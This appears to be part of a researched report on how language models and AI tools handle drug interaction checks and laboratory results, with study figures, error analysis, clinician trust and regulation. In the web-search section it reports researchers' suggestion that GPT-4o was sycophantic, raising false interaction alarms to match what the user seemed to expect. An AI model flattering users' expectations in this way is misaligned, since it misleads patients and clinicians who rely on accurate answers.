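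Excessive warnings can also cause alert fatigue, which leads doctors to ignore useful ones. The ClinicalKey AI researchers therefore advise against using the tool for automatic warnings that interrupt prescribing. They suggest that doctors consult it about difficult cases, where they can ask follow-up questions about an "avoid" recommendation. Doctors could then supply facts the rating leaves out, such as how badly the patient needs each drug. The study did not test whether ClinicalKey AI would change its advice appropriately in response, because the researchers asked about drug pairs without describing any patients.

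## Systems that add databases, retrieved text or human review

A language model working alone can draw only on what it learned in training. Developers have tried to make up for this by giving the model documents to read, connecting it to a drug database, training it further on drug pairs with known answers, or pairing it with a pharmacist. Each design removes only some errors, and web search has also added new ones.

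### Retrieving text before the model answers

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant text and adds it to the question before the model answers. The software divides documents, such as drug monographs, into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then converts the question in the same way and selects the passages with the most similar numbers. A chatbot with web access similarly uses a search engine to find text.

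Retrieval can fill gaps in a model's training. The FDA label for Paxlovid warns of an interaction with verapamil, so a system that retrieved the label would have had the warning that ChatGPT missed in 2023. Invented references should also become rarer, because the search, not the model, provides the links. But the search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misinterpret the right one. Retrieval also can't supply a medicine or symptom that the user forgot to mention.

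Retrieved text helps some models more than others. Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, gave five models a library of drug monographs and hospital protocols from Singapore and asked them to find prescribing errors. Retrieval improved four of the models but not the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51% of the errors without the library and 49% with it. The researchers suggest that some of the retrieved text was irrelevant or conflicted with what the model had learned. Copyright had also limited the library to local documents.

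Weaker models may benefit more from added information. *DART* (2025), which presents a dataset of official Italian drug documents, reports that small open models became effective at detecting interactions when given summaries of those documents. Without the summaries, GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 79% and a PPV of 69%.

A related test, *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, asked 62 health professionals to rate instructions for taking medicines. The median score was 66.5 for instructions from a small Llama model, 79.9 when the model was given patient leaflets, and 88.4 for instructions from ChatGPT-4.0. The difference between the two Llama scores could easily be due to chance.

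Retrieval does not help every newer model. The current version of *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) compares four models with and without retrieval on prescriptions for 12 patient profiles. Two reviewers rated five qualities, including the detection of interactions, and only GPT-5.6 Luna scored higher on all five with retrieval. Its largest gain was from 4.25 to 4.54, which is small for a test with so few patients.

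### GPT-4o with and without web search

In *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested the effect of web search in summer 2025. They wrote 83 lists of three to six medicines, each with one interaction or none according to Lexicomp. GPT-4o had to name the interacting pair or answer "No interaction". They submitted each list five times to the ordinary model and five times to a version that could run one web search.

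On average, 54.7% of the answers were correct without the search and 69.2% with it. But the improvement came entirely from lists that contained an interaction.

| Lexicomp's rating | Lists | Correct all five times without search | Correct all five times with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (monitor) | 30 | 7 | 19 |
| D (consider changing therapy) | 23 | 10 | 20 |
| X (avoid) | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| No interaction | 24 | 15 | 2 |

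When the model could search, the median share of correct answers for lists without an interaction fell from 100% to 40%. The model was also less consistent on these lists, giving more than one answer for 17 of the 24, compared with eight when it couldn't search.

Henry and colleagues suggest that the model may have been sycophantic, giving the answer the user seemed to expect. Sycophancy can't be the whole explanation, because the question was the same with and without the search. The search results probably contributed. Many web pages describe interactions, but few state that two particular drugs are safe together, so a search for several drug names will tend to return warnings. Some false alarms may also have been interactions listed in other databases but not in Lexicomp. The searching version was also a separate OpenAI model, so some differences may not be due to the search.

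The search's overall effect depends on how many of the lists contain an interaction, which was 71% in this test. With the search, the share of lists that GPT-4o got right all five times rose from 31% to 73% when there was an interaction and fell from 63% to 8% when there wasn't. At those rates, the search would lower the overall share if fewer than about 56% of lists contained an interaction. A patient might still prefer the version with the search because it missed far fewer interactions, but would have to check many of its warnings with a pharmacist.

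### How an answer with a citation can be wrong

The source cited for an AI tool's answer may not support that answer. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, September 2026) described errors in OpenEvidence, an AI search tool that, according to the company, almost two-thirds of US physicians use. Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues found that it gave wrong dosing recommendations for a heart medicine, including a dangerously high dose. When they asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question.

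Neither example concerned a drug interaction or a laboratory result, so they don't show how often OpenEvidence makes mistakes on those tasks. But the tool could misapply research on those tasks too. For example, a study of an interaction in healthy volunteers may not apply to someone with kidney failure, even if the tool summarises it accurately.

A model can also misread a relevant source. In one *SciKnowEval* (2024) test, GPT-4o had to list all the drug interactions described in a passage, and it often added incorrect ones. One of the passages reports that thioridazine, an antipsychotic, worsened tremor in elderly patients with Parkinson's disease who took it with amantadine, and that it is not known whether related antipsychotics have the same effect. If a model listed the related antipsychotics as interacting with amantadine too, its citation would lead to a real document about the right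 drugs, and a hurried reader might miss the error.

In other cases the model reports the source correctly, but the source is weak. For example, some of ClinicalKey AI's "high" evidence ratings may be based on single case reports. Another reputable database may also contain conflicting information. And if a cited page doesn't mention a drug pair, a model may wrongly present the omission as evidence that the combination is safe.

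Checking an answer means opening the source and confirming that it covers the same drugs, doses and kind of patient. This takes time, and many doctors use these tools to save time. Bergsbaken advises using AI tools alongside other resources.

### Looking up every pair in a database

In a stricter design, software, not the model, detects the interactions. The software identifies the medicines on a patient's list, converts brand names into ingredients and looks up every possible pair in an interaction database. The model receives only the entries that the software finds and explains them in plain language.

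Looking up each drug pair in a database prevents the model from skipping pairs in a long list and produces the same warnings each time. Database lookup also suits other facts that are easy to store in a table. For example, Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o for all the US formulations of 290 drugs, such as a 200 mg tablet or a 2% cream. It gave a complete and correct list for only 48% of the drugs and invented 330 formulations. A database lookup would avoid most of these errors.

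Mistakes can still occur before and after the lookup. If the model confuses one brand with another when reading the patient's notes, as gpt-oss-120b did with Monomil XL, the software will look up the wrong drug. The model may also overstate or understate how serious a listed interaction is. The database itself still contains many minor warnings and lacks some interactions, so the model should not present a missing entry as proof of safety.

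DrugGPT, described by Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A collaborative large language model for drug analysis*, comes close to this design but leaves the final answer to a model. It divides the work among three models:

1. One analyses the question and decides what information it requires.
2. Another extracts that information from a network of facts about diseases, symptoms and drugs, which the researchers built from Drugs.com, the website of Britain's National Health Service and the research database PubMed.
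3. The last one writes an answer from the extracted evidence and displays its sources.

DrugGPT was tested on 500 drug pairs with a common interaction and 500 without one. It answered 97.1% correctly, compared with 68.1% for Claude 3 Opus, 62.8% for GPT-4 and 40.2% for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5. ChatGPT scored below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that something other than a lack of knowledge lowered its score, such as answers that were not a clear "yes" or "no".

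Only DrugGPT had access to drug databases, so the comparison is good evidence that such access helps but weaker evidence that the three-model design does. The researchers also used an interaction checker to confirm that the 500 harmless pairs did not interact. If that checker shares its data with a source DrugGPT can read, the test partly measures how well DrugGPT copies the reference standard, as happened when Bing read Drugs.com. The 500 interactions were also among the most common, which a database is especially likely to contain.

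A model that reads the patient's notes might help decide which of the warnings found by a lookup should interrupt a doctor. *Enhancing Medication Safety with LLMs*, by De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis, describes HELIOT, a system that does this for allergies and earlier bad reactions. It retrieves a drug's ingredients, then checks the notes for signs that the patient has reacted to or tolerated them. On 1,000 artificial cases, it would have produced half as many interruptive alerts as a traditional system. Almost all its classifications were correct, but real notes are likely to be messier.

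### Training a model on labelled drug pairs

Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on examples of one task. De Vito, Ferrucci and Angelakis (2025), in *LLMs for Drug-Drug Interaction Prediction*, fine-tuned five models on 1,000 drug pairs from DrugBank, a large public database. Half of the pairs had a known interaction. Each model received the two drugs' names, their chemical structures written as text, and the genes and organisms they act on, and had to answer "interaction" or "no interaction".

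The table shows the results on 1,090 other DrugBank pairs, half of them interacting.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Sensitivity before | Sensitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.6% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 93.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 53.6% | 91.3% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 1.5B | 48.1% | 89.5% | 27.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 50.4% | 87.8% | 97.6% | 96.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 63.8% | 83.2% | 35.4% | 72.5% |

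Before fine-tuning, some models gave nearly the same answer to every pair. Qwen2.5 3B, for example, flagged almost all of them. Fine-tuning corrected this, but the scores after training may be slightly too high because the researchers used the same 1,090 pairs to choose between versions of some models and to score them.

MedGemma's training on general medical text had not prepared it for Blotske and colleagues' pair task, but the fine-tuned models had been trained on the exact question in their test.

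A cheaper alternative to further training is to put a few labelled drug pairs in the prompt. De Vito and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 reached 83.8% accuracy with ten examples chosen for their similarity to the pair in question, compared with 73.6% without examples. *Case-Based Reasoning Enhances the Predictive Power of LLMs in Drug-Drug Interaction* (2025) also found that similar pairs help, but that retrieving them alone performs worse than the best systems trained for the task. Its own method, which also gives the model information about how the drugs work, outperformed both simple retrieval and those trained systems.

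De Vito and colleagues then tested their fine-tuned models on 13 outside collections of drug interactions, after removing any interactions already in DrugBank. They added an equal number of drug pairs with no known interaction. According to the abstract, the small model Phi-3.5 had a sensitivity of 0.978 and an accuracy of 0.919.

The sensitivity and accuracy appear to be averaged differently. The sensitivity is an average that weights every collection equally, including one with only four pairs, and the accuracy calculated that way is 0.881. The published accuracy of 0.919 matches the result when all 43,894 pairs count equally, and the sensitivity calculated that way is about 0.985. Because half the pairs interacted, the specificity must then be 2 × 0.919 − 0.985, or about 0.85.

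When half the pairs interact, a specificity of 0.85 produces few false alarms relative to correct ones. The next table applies the same sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 pairs from settings where interactions are less common. The share of interacting pairs for Nepal comes from the study of discharged patients by Thapa and colleagues, and the share for Bursa comes from the study of intensive care patients by Ceylan and colleagues. The number of drug pairs in each study is an estimate.

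| Setting | Share of pairs that interact | True alarms | False alarms | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5's test | 50% | 4,925 | 730 | 87% |
| Nepal, any interaction in Micromedex | 15% | 1,478 | 1,241 | 54% |
| Bursa, interactions rated D by UpToDate | 2.5% | 246 | 1,424 | 15% |
| All pairs of drugs in DrugBank | 1% | 99 | 1,445 | 6% |

In the test, about seven in eight alarms were correct. The share would be just over half among the patients in Nepal, and about one in seven for serious interactions in Bursa. The Bursa figure is probably an overestimate, because the researchers trained the model to flag interactions of any severity, including those that UpToDate rates below D. The 1% for DrugBank is less relevant to patients, since the database includes many experimental drugs that nobody takes at home.

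A patient taking eight medicines that don't interact would get about four false alarms. The absence of an alarm would be much more informative than an alarm, since the model would miss only about four of the 250 interactions among 10,000 pairs in the Bursa example. By the same calculation, about 46% of DrugGPT's alarms in Bursa would be correct if it were equally accurate on interacting and harmless pairs.

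Real prescriptions may also be harder to assess than the drug pairs in the test. The researchers drew the harmless pairs at random from approved and experimental drugs, and there has been less time to record interactions for experimental drugs. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising which drugs are widely used. That would not help with a real medication list, where almost every drug is widely used.

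The labels are uncertain too. The outside collections contained 21,947 interactions that were not in DrugBank, so a pair's absence from DrugBank doesn't prove it is harmless. Some of the model's apparent false alarms may be real interactions that nobody has recorded. Finding these is the main advantage of a trained model over a lookup, which can only return what is in the database. But a one-word answer gives no mechanism, severity or source, so someone would have to investigate each alarm before acting on it.

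Logistic regression, a much simpler method that used only the genes each drug acts on, did about as well as the language model, Phi-3.5. Its accuracy was 0.918 when each collection counted equally, compared with 0.881 for Phi-3.5. Phi-3.5 did better when each pair counted equally (0.919 to about 0.90). However, logistic regression was trained on almost two million pairs and Phi-3.5 on only 1,000.

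### Pharmacists working with a model

Ong, Jin and colleagues also tested whether a model helps pharmacists find prescribing errors. They wrote 40 complex patient cases covering 16 specialties, with a median of 13 medication orders per case. The cases contained 91 errors based on reports from their hospital, including interactions, wrong doses, allergies and missing treatments. Six pharmacists at two hospitals each reviewed one set of seven or eight cases alone and another with the model's output. They did the two reviews in random order and had 90 minutes for each.

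The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet without retrieval, because the document library had not improved its performance. In an earlier version of the work, *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2024), three junior pharmacists used a retrieval system, so the two papers test different tools.

| | All errors found | Errors that could cause serious harm found |
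|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 46% | About 44% |
| Model alone | 51% | 52% |
| Pharmacist with model | 61% | 66% |

The paper calls these figures "accuracy", but they measure sensitivity, the share of known errors that the reviewer found and handled suitably. An improvement from 46% to 61% is plausible and would matter in practice, but it remains unproven because the differences among the three approaches were not statistically significant (p = 0.38) and six pharmacists are too few to represent the profession.

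False alarms did not increase. The expert panel judged 57% of the problems that pharmacists reported with the model's help to be real, compared with 52% of those reported without it. The paper's abstract gives an F1 score of 0.59 for pharmacists with the model, which matches the published precision and recall, but the body gives 0.49.

Pharmacists with the model found more errors in every category except dosing, where the share of errors they found fell from 52% to 43%. The researchers point out that recommended doses vary between countries and hospitals, and that Claude had learned from general text instead of current local guidelines. The pharmacists could have checked those guidelines but may have trusted the model instead. People who use automated systems often accept wrong suggestions that they would have rejected on their own, which is known as automation bias. With so few participants,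 the drop could also be due to chance.

Together, the model and the pharmacist found 61% of the errors. They would have found about 74% if they had missed errors independently and the pharmacist had accepted every correct suggestion, so either they tended to miss the same errors or the pharmacists rejected some correct suggestions. Adding a check that makes different mistakes, such as a database lookup, would help with the first problem, while clearer explanations might persuade pharmacists to accept more of the correct suggestions.

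### Adding intervals, questions and approval to laboratory results

For laboratory results, the most useful addition is often the laboratory's own reference interval. Hospital software already stores an interval with each result, so it could insert both into the prompt automatically. The model would then not have to recall a range, which older models did inconsistently in a study by Meyer and colleagues. When Ye and colleagues gave newer models the intervals, the models listed abnormal results almost without error.

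Ordinary software could also label each result low, normal or high before passing it to the model. The model would still have to do the harder work of relating the results to each other and to the patient, often without the patient's history.

LabTest Checker, a Polish system, collects some of this history. It imports the patient's results, then asks about symptoms, earlier illnesses and risk factors in a questionnaire that takes about two minutes. Szumilas, Ochmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of AI-Driven LabTest Checker for Diagnostic Accuracy and Safety*, describe it as "white-box machine learning", a type of AI whose reasoning people can inspect. They don't mention a language model, so their results can't be used as evidence about chatbots.

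The system was tested on 101 stable patients who came to an emergency department in Katowice between December 2022 and March 2023. It advised each patient how urgently to see a doctor, and a specialist in internal medicine judged the same cases without knowing the system's advice.

| Specialist's category | Patients | System agreed | System too urgent | System not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
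| Emergency | 7 | 7 | – | 0 |
| Urgent | 26 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| Routine | 59 | 43 | 16 | 0 |
| No doctor needed | 9 | 1 | 8 | – |

The system's assessment matched the specialist's in 74.3% of cases, and 25 of its 26 errors were overly cautious. It identified all seven emergencies, but with so few cases, its true sensitivity for emergencies could be as low as about 65%. It also recommended seeing a doctor to eight of the nine people who didn't need to.

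Szumilas and colleagues report that the system could have avoided 42 unnecessary medical visits. It told only one patient that no doctor was needed, so most of these must be emergency department visits that a routine appointment could have replaced. The system also identified the underlying cause correctly in 82.9% of cases, excluding patients it classed as urgent or an emergency, who made up about half the total. The specialist judged the causes after seeing the system's answers. Patients could also ask medical staff for help while completing the questionnaire, which they couldn't do at home.

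In another design, a language model drafts an explanation of the results, and a clinician edits and approves it before the patient reads it. The clinician may know about a medicine or symptom that is missing from the laboratory record, and can tone down an alarming comment about a slightly abnormal value. The clinician can also make clear that a result is urgent, which GPT-4 failed to do for severe anaemia in 2023.

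Clinicians will not catch every mistake in the drafts they approve. A busy clinician may check a fluent draft less carefully than they would interpret the results themselves, as may have happened when pharmacists used Claude's advice on doses. Omissions are especially easy to overlook because nothing on the page looks wrong. Hospitals could measure this risk in a simulation by adding errors to some drafts and counting how many the clinicians correct. They could also compare approved drafts with explanations that clinicians write unaided, which also contain mistakes.

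## How errors can harm patients and who is responsible for preventing them

A wrong answer from a language model harms a patient only if someone acts on it, or fails to act because of it, and nobody corrects the mistake in time. The danger therefore depends partly on who reads the answer. A pharmacist who asks about two drugs can compare the answer with an interaction checker, but a patient may have nothing to compare it with.

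### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

When a model misses an abnormal result or a drug interaction, the main danger is false reassurance, as with ChatGPT's answer about Paxlovid and verapamil. With laboratory results, the harm usually comes from delayed care. If a chatbot describes severe anaemia as something to mention to a doctor, the patient may wait weeks for an appointment. Such harm is hard to trace because the patient may never connect a later illness with the chatbot's answer.

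False alarms cause worry and unnecessary tests, and lead people to stop taking medicines. Weinstock (2026) describes a mild case in *Should I Talk to ChatGPT Like It's My Doctor?* Her ferritin was 204 µg/L, above a limit of 150, and her vitamin B12 was more than double the normal level. Her doctor was unavailable at the weekend, so she asked ChatGPT, which listed liver disease, blood disorders and, less commonly, some cancers as possible causes. It asked about supplements only after she had asked more questions. She had received a vitamin infusion two weeks earlier, which probably explained the B12.

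This is one person's account in a humorous magazine column, and she found the rest of the conversation helpful when she later spoke to her doctor. But a user who stopped reading after the first reply would have seen the cancers and not the likely explanation. Someone who responds to such a list by ordering another large panel of tests also has a good chance of getting another slightly abnormal result.

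A false alarm about a drug can be more dangerous, because the patient can act on it immediately. Someone who stops taking an anticoagulant to avoid an interaction raises their risk of a stroke, and suddenly stopping some epilepsy drugs can cause seizures.

A model can also identify a real problem but recommend the wrong response, for example by getting the direction of an interaction with tacrolimus wrong. Users may trust such an answer more than a vague one because it names the right drugs and gives a specific instruction.

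### How many false alarms a missed interaction is worth

Suppose a clinic reviews the medicines of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have an interaction that calls for a change of treatment. The clinic can choose between two tools. The numbers in this example are invented.

| | Tool A | Tool B | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| Specificity | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Patients with an interaction found | 95 | 75 | 0 |
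| Patients with an interaction missed | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| False alarms | 270 | 45 | 0 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 26% | 63% | – |

Tool A misses 20 fewer patients than Tool B but raises 225 more false alarms. Which tool is better depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The next table shows the total harm from each tool, counting each false alarm as 1 point and varying the points for a miss.

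| Cost of one miss | Tool A | Tool B | No tool | Lowest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 275 | 70 | 100 | Tool B |
| 5 | 295 | 170 | 500 | Tool B |
| 20 | 370 | 545 | 2,000 | Tool A |
| 50 | 520 | 1,295 | 5,000 | Tool A |

The two tools are equally good when a miss is 11.25 times as bad as a false alarm (225 / 20). Above that ratio, Tool A is better. If a miss were no worse than a false alarm, Tool A would be worse than having no tool.

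Studies that rank models by accuracy are effectively using the first row, because accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as one error each. Tool B is more accurate than Tool A (93% versus 72.5%), but a clinic worried about fatal interactions could reasonably choose Tool A.

The better choice also depends on how common these interactions are. If only 20 of the 1,000 patients had one, Tool A would miss four fewer interactions but raise 245 more false alarms. It would be worthwhile only if a miss were at least about 61 times as harmful as a false alarm. A sensitive tool that suits a ward of elderly patients on a dozen medicines may be a poor choice for healthy adults taking two or three.

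No single ratio between the harm of a missed interaction and the harm of a false alarm fits every case, because some drugs are much easier to replace than others. A tool could use a different threshold for each kind of interaction, although someone with clinical expertise would have to set the thresholds.

### Alert fatigue

Clinicians dismiss many correct warnings, although the example assumes that they act on every one. Van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed research on electronic prescribing in 2006 and found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. Those alerts came from conventional software, not language models.

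Doctors are often right to override an alert, so the override rate does not measure how often they make mistakes. The doctor may already be monitoring the patient, or the database may have listed an interaction that hardly matters.

In the invented example, alert fatigue could reverse the choice between the tools. Suppose clinicians act on 90% of Tool B's correct warnings but only 60% of Tool A's, because three-quarters of Tool A's alarms are false. Tool B would then protect 67 or 68 patients and Tool A only 57, even though Tool A detects more interactions. Tool A would protect as many patients as Tool B only if clinicians acted on at least 71% of its correct warnings.

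GPT-5's tendency to over-rate severity in intensive care is a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because clinicians may come to ignore its warnings. Researchers can't measure this effect by testing the model on its own, since it depends on how clinicians respond after weeks of use. They would have to record which warnings clinicians acted on and whether the share acted on fell over time.

### Automation bias

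Clinicians can also trust a tool too much. This automation bias can lead them to follow wrong advice or to miss a problem because the tool didn't mention it. Missing a problem is a particular risk with long medication lists.

In 2012, Goddard and colleagues pooled experiments on decision-support software that predated language models. They found that people were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when the software gave wrong advice than when they had no advice.

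In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested how doctors respond to wrong advice from a language model. They gave 44 doctors six written cases, with diagnostic suggestions from ChatGPT that the doctors could choose to consult. For half of the doctors, the researchers put errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those doctors scored an average of about 73%, compared with 85% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, they scored about 23 points lower than the others on those cases.

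All of these doctors had taken a course in using AI, so training did not remove the effect. But the cases tested diagnosis, and the doctors had no patient to question. The result supports the suspicion that automation bias explains why pharmacists found fewer dosing errors with Claude's help than alone. It doesn't show how often a pharmacist would accept a wrong answer about an interaction.

Fewer and more relevant warnings should reduce alert fatigue but could make automation bias worse, because a clinician who has learned that the tool is usually right has less reason to check it and may take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. One possible remedy for automation bias is to ask clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the model's output, at least for the riskiest decisions, although this uses up some of the time the tool was meant to save.

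### Potential harm and measured harm

In August 2026, Paola (2026) reported in *AI chatbots ‘insufficient’ source for meds info* that Copilot and Gemini gave "typically suboptimal" answers to clinical questions about medicines, though most of the answers were at low risk of causing harm. In the underlying study, *A real-world analysis of AI chatbot performance for medicines information enquiries*, Yorkston, Borrie and Chin (2026) put 20 questions to both chatbots in January and May 2024. A medicines information service in Christchurch, New Zealand, had answered the same questions in November 2023. The results therefore describe versions of the chatbots more than two years older than the news report.

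Each question began with the words "I'm a pharmacist". The questions covered pregnancy and breastfeeding, dosage, the preparation of medicines, interactions and side effects. Two medicines information pharmacists and a clinical pharmacologist compared the chatbots' answers with those of the service and agreed on a grade. These are the results from January:

| Result | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
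| Complete, enough to begin managing the patient, and no risk of harm | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Incomplete | 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| High risk of harm | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Prompted a review of the service's own answer | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

The results in May were not significantly different, but with 20 questions the study could have detected only a large change.

In the January test, graders rated each answer as no risk, low risk or high risk, according to a conference abstract by Yorkston and colleagues. They rated 34 of the 40 answers as low risk, so they thought most of the answers carried some risk. They rated none as high risk, but that result is compatible with a true rate of high-risk answers of up to about 7%. The uncertainty is even greater because both chatbots answered the same 20 questions.

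These imperfect answers may still be useful to specialists. In 12 of 40 cases (last row of the table), a chatbot's answer prompted the experts to look again at what their own service had written, possibly because it raised a point they had left out. Specialists can use an incomplete answer in this way because, unlike most patients, they know what is missing.

Andrikyan, Sametinger and Kosfeld's earlier study of Copilot, *Artificial intelligence-powered chatbots in search engines* (2024), gives a much more alarming figure. In April 2023, they asked the chatbot, then part of Microsoft's Bing, ten common patient questions about each of 50 widely used drugs. Its answers averaged 76.7% complete and 88.7% accurate compared with Drugs.com. Seven medication safety experts then judged what could happen if a patient followed the advice in 20 of the answers. According to Scimex's *Don't ditch your human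 GP for Dr Chatbot quite yet*, 22% of their ratings were for severe harm or death, 42% for mild or moderate harm and 36% for no harm.

The 22% applies only to 20 answers that the researchers had picked because they were inaccurate, incomplete or potentially dangerous, so it does not mean that Copilot's advice could seriously harm one patient in five. It amounts to between four and five answers, or just under 1% of all 500. The real share could be higher, since the experts did not rate the other 480.

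Much of the contrast between the two studies comes from how the answers were selected. The intended readers also differed, and a pharmacist would probably catch some bad advice that a patient would follow. Both studies were limited to measuring potential harm, meaning what experts think could happen, because nobody took or stopped a medicine based on the answers.

To measure harm, researchers must follow patients and record what happens to them, preferably with a comparison group. Ong and colleagues found that none of the 30 studies in their review, which covered work up to October 2024, had tested a model prospectively. Some later studies have, including the hospital test of Katana AI, but that study counted flagged interactions, not injuries. In *AI needs patient-level data to be ‘clinically useful’*, published in October, Paola (2026) described another review, which found "substantial"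 progress in AI methods for detecting drug interactions but placed them at an "early stage" of readiness for use with patients.

Harm caused by a chatbot is also hard to distinguish from harm that medicines already cause. Ong and colleagues cite a World Health Organization analysis in which up to 12% of patients in medical care experienced medication-related harm. If a patient on eight medicines falls, the doctor may not ask whether the patient consulted a chatbot. The lack of measured harm is therefore weak evidence that chatbots are safe.

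### Where no doctor or pharmacist is available

Many people use chatbots when they can't easily reach a professional. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people ask ChatGPT about healthcare every day, and that one in four of its more than 800 million regular users do so each week. An error that harmed one in a million of those daily users would harm 40 people a day. The questions also cover topics such as insurance, and OpenAI does not report how many concern blood tests or drug interactions.

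OpenAI also found that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside normal clinic hours, which it defines as 8 am to 5 pm. If clinics open only on weekdays, those hours make up 27% of the week, so 73% of conversations would fall outside them even if people wrote at a steady rate day and night. The figure therefore does not show that people turn to ChatGPT because clinics are closed, although most of them could not have phoned their doctor at that moment.

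To examine rural access, OpenAI counted health messages from "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. It reports an average of over 580,000 a week in late 2025. But its state counts, which it says cover a sample month, add up to only about 555,000. One of the two periods may be mislabelled, in which case the weekly figure could be about four times too high.

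The argument for using a chatbot in such places is that the alternative may be no advice. In the invented example above, Tool B missed 25 interactions, which would be poor compared with a careful pharmacist, but patients without any tool would have missed all 100. Even an answer that only prompts someone to phone a pharmacist the next morning could prevent harm.

OpenAI describes people who benefited from using ChatGPT. A woman in San Francisco asked about her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision, and ChatGPT warned of a possible stroke caused by very high blood pressure. Her mother went to hospital and recovered most of her sight in the affected eye. Another user, who has a rare clotting disease, had ChatGPT review his medicines, and it raised concerns about interactions and his kidneys. These cases show that benefit is possible, but OpenAI chose them for a report that promotes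 its product, so they can't show how often users benefit or are harmed.

Stronger evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Kenya with few doctors. Korom and colleagues studied nearly 40,000 visits there in 2025. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. The study did not find a clear difference in how many patients later felt better. OpenAI took part in the research.

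In that study, a trained clinician examined the patient and decided what to do with each warning. People using ChatGPT at home have to supply the information and judge the warning themselves, so the result can't be applied directly to them. Mistakes also do more harm where pharmacies are scarce, because a patient who gets a false alarm may stop a medicine without first asking a pharmacist, as a patient in a city could.

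Using a chatbot is therefore easiest to justify when its advice is easy to reverse, such as arranging a call or seeking urgent care for dangerous symptoms, and hardest to justify when it advises stopping or changing a prescribed drug, or ignoring a result that the laboratory has marked as abnormal.

### What regulators require

Regulators decide whether software is a medical device mostly by its intended purpose. A program sold to hospitals for checking prescriptions can fall under device law, while a general chatbot that answers the same questions may not.

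In the United States, Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a device in 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
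- It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, instead of relying mainly on them.

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the FDA's current interpretation, which is not legally binding. The agency issued it on January 29 to replace a version from January 6. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation and ethics, lists drug interaction alerts among the functions that typically meet the third condition, though they must also meet the other three.

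The fourth condition could be difficult for a language model working alone to meet. A model that answers from its training has no database entry to show, and the explanation it writes may not give the real reason for its warning. A system that retrieves documents can at least show its sources.

In the January 6 version, the FDA relaxed one rule by saying it would not enforce device requirements against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation, provided only one option is "clinically appropriate". Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency did not define the phrase. For many drug interactions, a doctor could change the dose, replace either drug or monitor the patient, so a tool that displays only "avoid" might not qualify.

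The exemption covers only software for professionals. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance does not address consumer tools. OpenAI wants a clearer route to approval for consumer tools and argues that the FDA's usual disease-by-disease evaluation would be impractical for AI that covers every disease. The argument has some merit, but drug interactions and common blood tests are narrow enough for a company to test separately. OpenAI would also benefit commercially from lighter requirements.

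In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment. Software that informs such decisions generally falls into class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A parallel regulation covers laboratory tests and their software. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a device that needs this outside assessment, and adds requirements for risk management, data quality and human oversight.

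The United Kingdom is planning broader changes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission, which reported on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes a proposal under which new models would first work under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation only after they had proved safe in practice. The commission also wants continuous monitoring, a public source of information about each device's safety, and stronger enforcement powers.

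As part of such monitoring, a hospital could test each new version of the model on the same set of drug pairs and laboratory reports to see whether it performs worse than the previous one.

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Accepting them does not by itself change the law. Catherine Shuster Bruce, a doctor and editor at BMJ Group, told Weinstock that month that ChatGPT "currently sits outside medical device regulation".

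### Who answers for a mistake

An AI system has no legal personality in England and Wales, as Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare* points out, so a patient cannot sue the model. Responsibility has to rest with people and organisations, such as the developer, the hospital or the professional who used the answer. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies* (2026) says that health professionals still lack clarity about their share of the responsibility.

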